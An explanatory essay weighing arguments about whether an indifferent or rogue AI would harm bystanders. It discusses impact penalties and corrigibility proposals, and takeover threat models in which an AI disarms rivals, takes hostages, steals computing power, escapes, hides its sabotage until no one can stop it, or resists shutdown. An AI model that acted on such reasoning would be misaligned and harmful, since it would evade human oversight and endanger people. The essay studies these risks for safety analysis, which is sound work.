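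They expect advanced AI to develop open-ended goals because there are strong incentives to build it that way. For example, a shopkeeper would rather have an agent that keeps finding ways to increase sales than one that meets this month's quota and then waits for instructions. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that companies pursuing growth are likely to train AI to pursue growth too.

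This is plausible for an AI that runs a business or an investment fund, but much paid work is bounded. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants it to stop once the flight is booked. A company can also grow without limit by selling millions of bounded jobs, as a taxi firm does. The incentives are therefore weaker evidence about the goals of AIs than about those of the companies that sell them. A rogue AI may also have a goal that nobody intended.

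Even an open-ended goal might not justify seizing everything. Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than moderate power, and that an AI might do better with methods designed for its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals, and that an AI could use both kinds of method. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people also look after their health in other ways. Their reply is good when gaining extra power has little downside for the AI. For a bounded goal, its strength depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources shrinks.

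### How much it takes to stop one enemy

Suppose an AI must disable a target, and r units of resources give it a success probability of

1 − 2^(−r)

One unit of resources gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success, two give it 75 per cent, and each further unit halves the remaining chance of failure. The AI values success at 1 and failure at 0. If gathering resources has no downside for the AI, it never stops, because the nth unit adds 2^(−n) to its chance of success, which is always more than zero.

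Now suppose the AI's score is its chance of success minus 0.001 for each unit it takes. The ninth unit adds about 0.002 to the chance of success and the tenth adds slightly less than 0.001, so the AI stops at nine, with a 99.8 per cent chance of success, instead of taking units without limit.

How modest the goal must be depends on the cost and on how quickly the chance of failure falls as the AI gains resources. The second row below uses a different formula, in which that chance falls more slowly.

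| Chance of success with r units | Units taken at a cost of 0.001 each | Units taken at a cost of 0.000001 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−r) | 9 | 19 |
| r / (r + 1) | 31 | 999 |

Making resources a thousand times cheaper only roughly doubles what the AI takes in the first row, but multiplies it by about 32 in the second. An AI that doesn't know how tough its target is could easily be in the second situation, because the failure of a modest force would suggest that the target is tough. Resources would probably also become cheaper for an AI as it grew more capable, so the same goal could become more dangerous to others.

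The calculation so far has left out bystanders. Harm to them changes what the AI does only if the AI gives that harm weight or somebody can penalize the AI for causing it. Suppose every unit the AI takes belongs to a bystander, and losing it does that person 0.05 of harm on the AI's scale. With the first formula and a basic penalty of 0.001 a unit, an indifferent AI still takes nine units. An AI that gave the harm full weight would face a total penalty of 0.051 a unit and stop at four. If the AI were indifferent but the owners could fight back, adding an expected penalty of 0.01 a unit, it would stop at six.

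Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the first of these possibilities explicit in reinforcement learning. When their agent finishes its work, leaving the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward at that step, and γ is the discount rate. Each V is one possible measure of how well others could do from s′, and P(V) is the probability the agent gives it. α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent is oblivious to its effects on everyone else. An agent that cares about people on average may still leave a small group unprotected, since a large gain for others can outweigh that group's loss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses only the lowest of the possible values.

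Governments can try to create the second possibility, a cost that even an indifferent AI has to take into account. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on energy and computing power, and Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the harm they do to others. In the example, a tax of 0.05 a unit would make an indifferent AI stop at four, just as a caring one would. But an AI that steals computing power may avoid the tax.

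### Making sure

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI with a bounded goal may not be harmless even after reaching it. An AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips could have miscounted them, and a sensible agent would never rule this out completely. If it cares about nothing else, it has a reason to keep counting and to build better instruments for counting. An AI that has to sink a submarine faces the same problem, and must also consider that the wreck might be a decoy.

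One reply is that the AI should be a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea, using an aspiration level to separate acceptable from unacceptable results. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses this as a function that equals 1 when a result is above that level and 0 otherwise. But an AI that maximises the expected value of this function is maximising its chance of getting above the level, so Bostrom's objection applies to it in full. The AI escapes the objection only if it accepts any plan that is likely enough to work.

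Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. In the submarine example, five units give it a 96.9 per cent chance, so it may stop there. But taking nine units, or nine hundred, is also acceptable. If the simplest plan it finds is to seize the whole port, it could do so.

Setting the aspiration level too high can also prevent the AI from settling on any action. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner that scores each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it chose that action by how far the action's results exceed or miss the aspiration level. If every action falls short, repeating one makes its score worse, so the learner keeps trying others. An AI that insisted on a 99.99 per cent chance of success when 99 per cent was the best available might likewise keep experimenting, perhaps on things that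 belong to other people.

An upper limit on success seems to help. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected result within a set range and use further criteria, including safety, to choose how to achieve it. With a range of 95 to 97 per cent, five units would be acceptable and six would be too many. However, the AI could gather twenty units and use a random number generator to decide whether to attack, with a 96 per cent chance that it does. Its overall chance of success would still be within the range, even though it had taken four times as many units. Protecting bystanders therefore depends mostly on the further criteria.

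O'Neill and colleagues favour a kind of satisficing in which the AI must meet several thresholds at once and can't trade one off against another. If one threshold were that the neighbouring towns keep their water, their residents would have real protection. But they would be safer because premise 1 was false, since the AI's final goal would then concern the towns as well as its target.

A time limit answers Bostrom's objection more directly. If the AI cares only whether the submarine is out of action at noon on Friday, it has no reason to keep checking after that, because nothing it does then can affect the result. Before noon, though, it may still want to be surer, and it has less time to find a careful method. A deadline can also leave too little time to gather resources, as in Gallow's case of an AI that must deliver milk as soon as possible. In most real conflicts, the AI's makers would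 have a reason to leave the deadline out, since an enemy can come back on Saturday and an AI that stopped caring on Friday would be a poor guardian.

The third reply is that a risk-averse AI might avoid a fight with the rest of the world when it already had most of what it wanted. This doesn't help if success and failure are the only outcomes that matter to the AI. If costs are ignored, an AI that maximises expected value would then choose the plan most likely to succeed, however much it valued success.

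Risk aversion matters when the AI can get more or less of what it wants. Suppose it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. It can accept a deal that gives it 25 units for certain, or start a war with a 40 per cent chance of winning 100 units and otherwise nothing. A risk-neutral AI would fight, because the war yields 40 units on average. The risk-averse AI values the deal at 5 and the war at 4, so it takes the deal.

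But suppose the AI already has 100, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a neighbour will one day destroy all of it. Disarming the neighbour would use up 30 and remove the danger. A risk-neutral AI would leave the neighbour alone, because it would then expect to keep 80, compared with 70 after disarming the neighbour. The risk-averse AI values a guaranteed 70 at about 8.4 and the gamble at 8, so it disarms the neighbour. Bystanders who could be a threat may therefore be worse off near a risk-averse AI than near a risk-neutral one.

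### Penalties for changing the world

It would be hard to list everything outside a task that an AI ought to leave alone. Several researchers have instead tried to make the AI avoid large changes of any kind. This would limit how the AI could pursue its goal without anyone having to name the people it might harm.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the utility function

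U = u − μR

Here u is the value of the AI's task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact is penalized. The value u needs an upper bound, because otherwise a large enough gain could outweigh any penalty. The AI should also be able to get close to that bound fairly easily.

To measure R, they compare the world in which the AI is switched on (X) with the one in which it is not (¬X). One version uses a huge list of readings, possibly billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w stands for all the readings in a possible world w, then

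R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

R is large if switching on the AI makes some combination of readings much more or less likely. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing the readings. The AI doesn't have to understand why Dhaka matters or care about anyone who lives there. But this also means that a fishing village is protected only if the readings reflect what happens to it.

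Choosing μ is a serious problem. Designers could start with a high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may be no safe value, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research. Many low-impact AIs could also have a large combined impact. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, found many problems even in defining low impact.

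Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which measures impact by changes in what the agent itself could achieve. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the reward it could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty and the agent's adjusted reward are

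Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves the vase. The penalty counts gains in the ability to achieve goals as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

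In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce conservative behaviour. But the simplest version of the method failed a test of whether the agent would leave its off switch alone. This version compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal, and the discount rate is the experiments' default of 0.996, the penalty before scaling is only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. An agent that uses a model to look several steps ahead can detect the difference.

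In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The side effects were disturbances to patterns of green cells, which the agent had no reward for preserving. In one task, the agent with the penalty earned 111 per cent of the reward of a similar agent without it and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

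These results are encouraging, but the method protects other people only indirectly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that penalties of this type are based on effects on the agent's own future abilities. They give the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps carrying it all shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent could return the tool at any time, so its own options have hardly changed, but its colleagues can't do their work.

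A penalty can also measure the wrong kind of impact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of harmless gas. People downwind would then be worse off because of the penalty. Measuring impact against what would happen if the AI did nothing can also be a mistake, because doing nothing is not always safe. An AI driving a car on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing.

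More recent work has refined these penalties, but the main difficulties remain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares each action with doing nothing, but penalises only negative changes, so that an agent isn't punished for improving things. However, Turner and colleagues penalised gains too, because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes more able to achieve its goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, because they need to observe the state of the world.

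*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their environment. The penalty is the average change in the agent's expected value for each auxiliary measure, based on its beliefs before and after acting. It is the fourth of five terms in the agent's utility function. In order of priority, they are deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact and doing the task. The task reward is bounded, so the other terms can be weighted heavily enough that no amount of success at the task makes up for violating them. Nayebi proves that in a one-step model the best policy is always to wait for the human's decision, and that small errors in learning these terms allow only a limited chance of failure.

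This proposal is more complete than a single penalty, but its guarantee of benefit to humans assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the AI off whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown. The proof defines "worse" by the value of the task. If that value doesn't account for harm to a village downstream, the overseer could follow the rule perfectly and still let the AI flood the village.

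## How pursuing one target can harm everyone around it

Suppose an AI plans to drain a reservoir to recover a wreck from the bottom. The village below the dam has nothing to do with its goal, but the AI might still attack the villagers because they could close the sluices, threaten them to make the dam's engineers open the sluices, or flood their houses as a side effect of releasing the water.

One way to tell these apart is to ask how the plan would go if the villagers had never existed. In 1989, the philosopher Warren Quinn made a similar distinction between harming people to remove an obstacle they pose and harming them to benefit from their presence.

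| Route to harm | How the plan would go without the bystanders | What would make them safer |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle or future danger | Better | Being unable to interfere, or being costly to attack |
| Means | Worse | The AI having an easier way to get what it wants |
| Spillover | The same | Distance, or methods that affect only the target |

Premise 3 of the bystander argument is that bystanders are not obstacles, and premise 4 is that there is no spillover. Using people as means is closest to a failure of premise 2, since the plan needs something from them, even if only their fear. The distinction matters because a protection against one route to harm can be useless against another. If the villagers stay quiet and unarmed, the AI may conclude that they won't touch the sluices, but their houses will still flood.

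### Survivors who could build a rival

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even peaceful strangers might be a danger to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because people who have just built one could build another. They might be no match for the first one, but the second could be, and it could compete for the same matter and energy. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than making everything the AI builds proof against a future rival, and easier than watching people closely enough to stop them from building one, since they would be trying to evade the surveillance.

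This is a serious objection to premise 3 because it applies even without a quarrel. The villagers can promise not to touch the sluices, but they can't easily prove that neither they nor their grandchildren will ever build a powerful AI.

The argument depends on what the AI wants and for how long. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI's objective favours resisting human interference only if resistance has a higher expected value than accepting it, once all the downsides are included. It may not if, for instance, the task is already complete or another system can take it over. The same reasoning applies to pre-empting a rival. A competitor that would take years to build poses little threat to an AI that wants a submarine out of action by Friday, but a serious one to an AI that wants to guard against the submarine forever.

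Soares writes about humanity as a whole, but his argument applies most strongly to bystanders who could build a superintelligence themselves. A fishing village couldn't, but another country with advanced chip factories, large data centres and experienced researchers might. The AI could destroy that country's factories and leave its people alive, though it would still endanger them if it also destroyed the power stations that supply both data centres and hospitals. And if the AI couldn't tell who had kept a copy of a powerful model, it might suspect a much larger group.

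### Whether watching people would be cheaper

Several people who replied to Soares think he overestimates the difficulty of surveillance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion. According to another reply, several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The guards would mostly be copies of machines that the AI society already had everywhere else.

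This reply is plausible for an AI that already dominates the world, but knowing that an option takes few resources isn't enough to predict what an indifferent AI would do. Suppose the AI would lose 100 units if a rival took everything from it. For each policy, the table adds the units the AI spends carrying it out to the expected loss from a rival that appears anyway. The figures are invented.

| The AI's position | Ignore people | Monitor them | Attack them |
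|---|---|---|---|
| Recently escaped and weak | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Strong enough to attack cheaply, but still vulnerable | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Dominant | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The weak AI monitors people because an attack would provoke retaliation it can't withstand. The vulnerable AI attacks. The dominant AI would lose almost nothing by either monitoring or attacking, but it would lose slightly less by attacking. With no other preference, it attacks to save a hundred-thousandth of what it stands to lose. If monitoring had the slightly smaller loss, it would keep people under guard. The reply that a dominant AI could easily monitor people therefore shows mainly that it would need very little reason to spare them, not that it would have one. People kept under permanent guard would also survive without being left alone.

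The middle row describes the period that worries Christiano more. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, although the numbers above show that this depends on how weak it is and how well people can hit back. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would be less confident of winning without killing people. Its rough guess is that, if a takeover happens and industrial growth afterwards doesn't wipe out humanity, the struggle for power kills about 25 per cent of people on average, with possible outcomes ranging from almost nobody to the majority.

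Bystanders may be in the most danger when an AI's enemy is another AI. Christiano thinks that war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If both sides are growing quickly, the one that gets ahead by a few days may win a much larger share of everything, so each has a strong reason not to slow down for the people caught between them. People could die this way even if each AI's only enemy were the other. Soares considers this less likely because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage early, which would keep any such war short. If he is right, the fighting would endanger people less, but no rival would remain to restrain the winner.

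### People who are useful to the plan

An AI that can't do everything itself will need people for some tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rogue AI without good robots could pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks, covertly influence political leaders or break into critical infrastructure. Bystanders could benefit from being paid but usually not from being hacked, and the victim of a hack may have nothing to do with the AI's task. In July 2026, for example, AI agents working on a test broke into the company Hugging Face.

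Christiano suggests that a weak AI might also threaten large numbers of people, and carry out some of the threats, to make others back down. A hostage is useful only if someone who can affect the outcome cares about her, so the target's relatives and fellow citizens are at greater risk than strangers on another continent. A general who cares about civilians everywhere gives the AI more potential hostages.

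Being useful can also keep people alive. An AI that depends on a power company's engineers has a reason to keep them healthy and at work, at least until it can replace them. But the Asurans had a use for human deaths rather than human labour, so usefulness protects bystanders only if the AI's plan works better with them alive.

### Two worms, each with one country to attack

Two computer worms show how much work it can take to harm only the target. People designed both, so they are not evidence of what an AI would choose. Each had a fairly narrow purpose, but they affected outsiders very differently.

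The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. But the worm's destructive code activated only if it found particular industrial controllers attached to particular equipment. On an ordinary office computer, the worm tried to spread further but did not sabotage nearby machinery. It was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012.

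The NotPetya worm appeared in June 2017, hidden in an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying didn't bring the files back. According to the British government, the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, but the worm's indiscriminate design caused it to spread further. A multinational with one infected office in Ukraine could lose computers all over the world.

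In February 2018, the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which it called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, with damage in the billions of dollars. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million. When American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, they put the combined losses of just three victims, one of them a hospital group in Pennsylvania, at nearly $1 billion. The worm even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Some analysts suspect that the attackers welcomed the damage to foreign companies as a warning against doing business in Ukraine, in which case the harm to some outsiders served the attackers' aims and was not just spillover.

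Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of bystanders' computers but did most of them little harm, so the number of outsiders an attack reaches is a poor measure of the harm it does them. The harm was limited because Stuxnet's designers programmed it to recognise its target and do nothing elsewhere, which took detailed knowledge of the targeted plant and a lot of extra engineering. Without that work, wanting to damage only the centrifuges would not have been enough to protect bystanders.

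### Why an indifferent attacker might not check

A designer who can make a weapon precise still needs a reason to do so. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to strike a building where its enemy might be. Let p be the probability that the enemy is there, V the value of hitting the enemy, c the cost of a strike and h the weight the AI gives to hitting a bystander by mistake. It strikes if

pV > c + (1 − p)h

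Suppose an AI values hitting its enemy at 1,000 and the resources used in each strike at 1. If it gives hitting bystanders by mistake as much weight as hitting the enemy, it strikes a location only when the chance that the enemy is there exceeds roughly 50 per cent. If it is indifferent to bystanders, it strikes whenever that chance exceeds 0.1 per cent. If an indifferent AI had narrowed its enemy's location to 500 equally likely buildings, each would have a 0.2 per cent chance of containing the enemy, so the AI would find every building worth striking, even though 499 contain only bystanders.

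The AI would check first if checking took few enough resources. If inspecting a building took 0.1 units of resources and striking one took 1, inspecting all 500 buildings and then striking the right one would take 51 units, compared with 500 for striking them all. So an AI may be precise to save resources. This reason applies more to bombs than to software, because once somebody has written a worm, running the destructive part on another thousand computers takes almost no extra resources.

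Secrecy is another possible reason for precision. Stuxnet fed the plant's operators false readings so that they wouldn't notice the sabotage, and wrecking 40,000 computers abroad would have drawn attention to it. An AI that needed to stay hidden would have a similar reason to leave outsiders' machines running, but it would lose that reason once it was fighting openly or nobody was left who could stop it. A record of careful attacks may therefore not predict how the AI will behave once it no longer needs to hide.

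Even a precise attacker makes mistakes. If a cyberweapon reaches a million computers and wrongly identifies one in a thousand as its target, it damages about a thousand that belong to bystanders. To cause no more accidental harm than an AI that acts locally, an AI that acts on a large scale needs a far lower error rate.

### Harm through shared surroundings

An AI with accurate weapons could still harm bystanders through its other activities. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. In one of his examples, an AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, and the Earth freezes. Christiano finds it more plausible, and more important, that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate.

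A rough calculation shows how this could happen without pollution in the usual sense. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's nuclear-powered factories started out using energy at the same rate as humanity and doubled their use every year.

| Years of doubling | Energy use | Approximate direct warming |
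|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | Negligible |
| 6 | 1,300 terawatts | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 10,000 terawatts | 5°C |
| 13 | 160,000 terawatts | 60°C |

These temperatures are for a planet that has warmed until it radiates away the extra heat, and they leave out feedbacks such as melting ice. Solar power on the ground would add much less heat, and an AI might slow down or move its factories into space. It would also have reason to keep its computers cool, although machines can work in places where wheat can't grow. The calculated warming would be the same whoever the AI considered its enemy.

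In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively in this way. He thinks they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Farmers whose harvests fail in the ninth year would presumably try to shut down the factories in the tenth. This could save them, but it would also give the AI a new reason to attack them. Premises 3 and 4 are linked because bystanders who suffer enough spillover are likely to become obstacles.

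### What happened to other species

The decline of wild species is the largest real case of harm without hostility. Hardly anyone who clears a forest for cattle wants to harm the animals in it. The *Global Assessment Report on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* (2019), by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, estimated that around a million species face extinction. It also estimated that changes in the use of land and sea, such as clearing forest for farms, were the largest direct cause of recent human damage to nature, accounting for about 30 per cent of it.

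Premise 2 of the bystander argument fails for much of that 30 per cent, because the farmer takes land that the frogs live on. Fishing, hunting and logging, which account for about 23 per cent more, take the organisms themselves. Climate change and pollution, at about 14 per cent each, are closer to pure spillover. A frog can therefore lose its pond to a farmer who wants the land, or to fertiliser that washes in from a field a mile away, without anyone hating frogs.

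Bengio and colleagues also use this comparison, and add one to invasive species. They argue that because AI systems are designed to do what humans do, the systems would compete for humanity's place as an invasive species competes for a native one's. The invasive species comparison is more convincing for work than for habitat. An AI that takes over an accountant's job needs electricity, chips, cooling and space for its machines, but not the accountant's food or house. A desert might suit it better than a river valley. Its needs could overlap with people's less than a farmer's overlap with a frog's, at least while its demand for energy and land is modest.

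The analogy with wildlife fails in other ways too. Unlike frogs, people can find out who is draining their pond, negotiate with him or destroy his pump. People also have some influence over AIs' goals, because they build and train them. And billions of people have damaged wildlife over centuries, most of them with no way to coordinate. One AI with a single plan might find it much easier to avoid unwanted side effects, if it had any reason to.

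However, wild species have had some protection that bystanders couldn't count on from an indifferent AI. Many people love animals, and some give up money and land to protect them. The species figures show what happened when the stronger party cared a little, though unevenly and often too late, so they could understate how badly the weaker party would do without any care at all.

### The case for mutual avoidance

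Other examples from nature support a more hopeful view. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone, apparently because they catch more rodents there than on their own. Swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly anybody thinks about plankton. Human groups often behave similarly. Even rival criminal gangs commonly divide a city between them because a fight to the finish would be too damaging. On this view, agents with different aims usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and there is no reason to assume that AI will be an exception.

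A rogue AI might be vastly more capable than people, but those who expect it to leave bystanders alone argue that this alone wouldn't favour violence, because greater capability makes both attacking people and avoiding them easier. A better boat, for example, makes it easier to kill jellyfish, but also easier to go and swim somewhere else.

That reply is correct, but avoidance works only if the AI can get what it wants somewhere else. Counting all the species that people ignore also makes humanity's record with other species look better than it is. Many of them have survived because nobody wanted the place where they live, so their survival is little evidence of what happens when somebody does. Even plankton, which people have no conflict with, live in water that human carbon dioxide emissions are making more acidic.

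This kind of peace can sometimes hold even when one side is much stronger. Bengio and colleagues argue that deals between groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning, as with two nuclear-armed states. But a gardener who could easily destroy a wasps' nest may leave it alone, because a sting would hurt and he gains little by removing it. The wasps are safe only while the risk of being stung outweighs that gain, so they lose this protection when he decides to build a shed there.

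Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this more precise with a bargaining model. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, humans need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. But an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will leave them that fifth only if a breakdown in relations would make it lose more than a fifth of what it could produce with all the resources.

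Suppose the AI could produce 100 units and humans could destroy 30 of them. That gives humans enough leverage to keep a fifth of the resources, because 30 per cent is more than a fifth. If the AI's potential output grows to 1,000 units and humans can still destroy only 30, their leverage falls to 3 per cent and they can no longer keep a fifth. They could still be as well off as before if s had also risen tenfold, because they would then need only 2 per cent of the resources. Deterrence therefore requires a threat that keeps pace with the AI's output, relative to what people need. People can be much weaker than the AI and still deter it, but deterrence becomes hard to sustain if the AI improves much faster than their ability to hurt it.

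Mohseni also considers the objection that an AI which doesn't need humans can leave them alone, and notes Barnett's argument that such an AI has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. In that case people, however weak, lose nothing when relations break down. Otherwise, the AI could make people worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

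Unlike deterrence, peaceful indifference doesn't require a balance of power, but it does require the AI to stay out of people's way. Premises 2 and 4 already claim that it would, so a defender of the bystander argument can't use indifference as independent evidence for them.

Deterrence is also unlikely to protect all bystanders equally. In Mohseni's model, a group keeps its bargaining power only if it controls something the AI can't get from anyone else. If several countries can supply the same ore, the AI can make them compete, and each gets no more than it would if it refused to deal. A country with the only suitable chip factory might be able to negotiate terms for itself, but they wouldn't necessarily cover its neighbours.

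## Whether an indifferent AI would bother to spare people

After a takeover, even a country with the only suitable chip factory couldn't bargain, because the AIs could take the factory. People would have no say in what happened to them, whether they had built the AIs, fought them or never heard of them. Researchers who agree that a takeover would be terrible disagree about whether it would kill everyone. Some think it almost certainly would, while others put the chance at about one in four.

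Much of the disagreement concerns two kinds of AI that would act alike in ordinary circumstances. A strictly indifferent AI gives people's survival no weight, while an AI with slight care gives it some, perhaps only a millionth of the weight it gives to everything else it wants. Someone who would pay a hundredth of a penny to save a beetle treads on about as many beetles as someone who would pay nothing, because watching every step takes more effort than a hundredth of a penny is worth. But an AI that controlled a solar system might find sparing people so easy that slight care would be enough.

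### Why an AI could want both the Sun and the Earth

Optimists about a strictly indifferent AI usually argue that Earth holds a tiny part of the solar system's matter and energy, so the AI might mine the asteroids and leave Earth alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers that it can use the Sun and also burn Earth's living things for fuel, provided they yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. He recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is true of all the land on Earth, burning everything on it would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A strictly indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo even this trivial gain.

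Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, makes the same point about sunlight. He supposes that an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share of the light, with both distances in metres, is

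πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you.

The reasoning is easier to follow with two quantities. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing people, and w the weight it gives to their survival, measured on the same scale. If nothing else gives it a reason to spare them, it does so only if

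w > c

A strictly indifferent AI places no value on people's survival, so it won't give up any resources to spare them. The solar system's size reduces the share of resources needed to spare people, but it doesn't make the AI value them. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care would spare people even in a much smaller solar system. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

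Some readers objected to the comparison with Arnault because he has given large sums to charity, around $100 million by one reader's estimate. But Yudkowsky meant only that wealth doesn't make people pay for things they don't want, and Arnault presumably gave to causes he cared about. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something, and most of us agree to that more readily than we give something away. This is true of humans, who generally recognise that others own things. But if an AI gives no weight to anyone's claims to own things, leaving sunlight for Earth is as wasteful to it as handing over the same amount of energy from its own stores.

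The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight, and many possible AIs might be content with much less. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. So the unambitious AIs don't protect anyone from the ambitious ones. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, similarly argues that in a world with many AIs, if even some want to expand industry quickly, that expansion will happen unless the others stop them or they all reach an agreement.

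This is a good reply to the hope that most AIs will be modest. The reply is weaker if the first AI to take over is modest, because that AI could stop people from building a greedier one, though only by keeping them under guard.

### What slight care could buy

In his reply to Soares, Paul Christiano accepts that a strictly indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but he thinks other causes of death are more likely. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. Christiano therefore thinks Soares should have argued about whether an AI would care at all, rather than about how it would use the Earth.

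Christiano's figure and Yudkowsky's measure different things. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight with the output of one star, whereas Christiano considers everything the AI could ever reach. On that scale, one planet's sunlight is negligible, and sparing people would mainly delay the AI. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay would permanently lose about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies, because the universe is expanding. By that estimate, a month's delay would lose about one in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

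People spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that to preserve the environment or avoid killing strangers, and even to treat fictional characters well or respect gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be similarly messy, and that there are many ways it could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that an AI would care slightly, but not a chance as low as 10 per cent.

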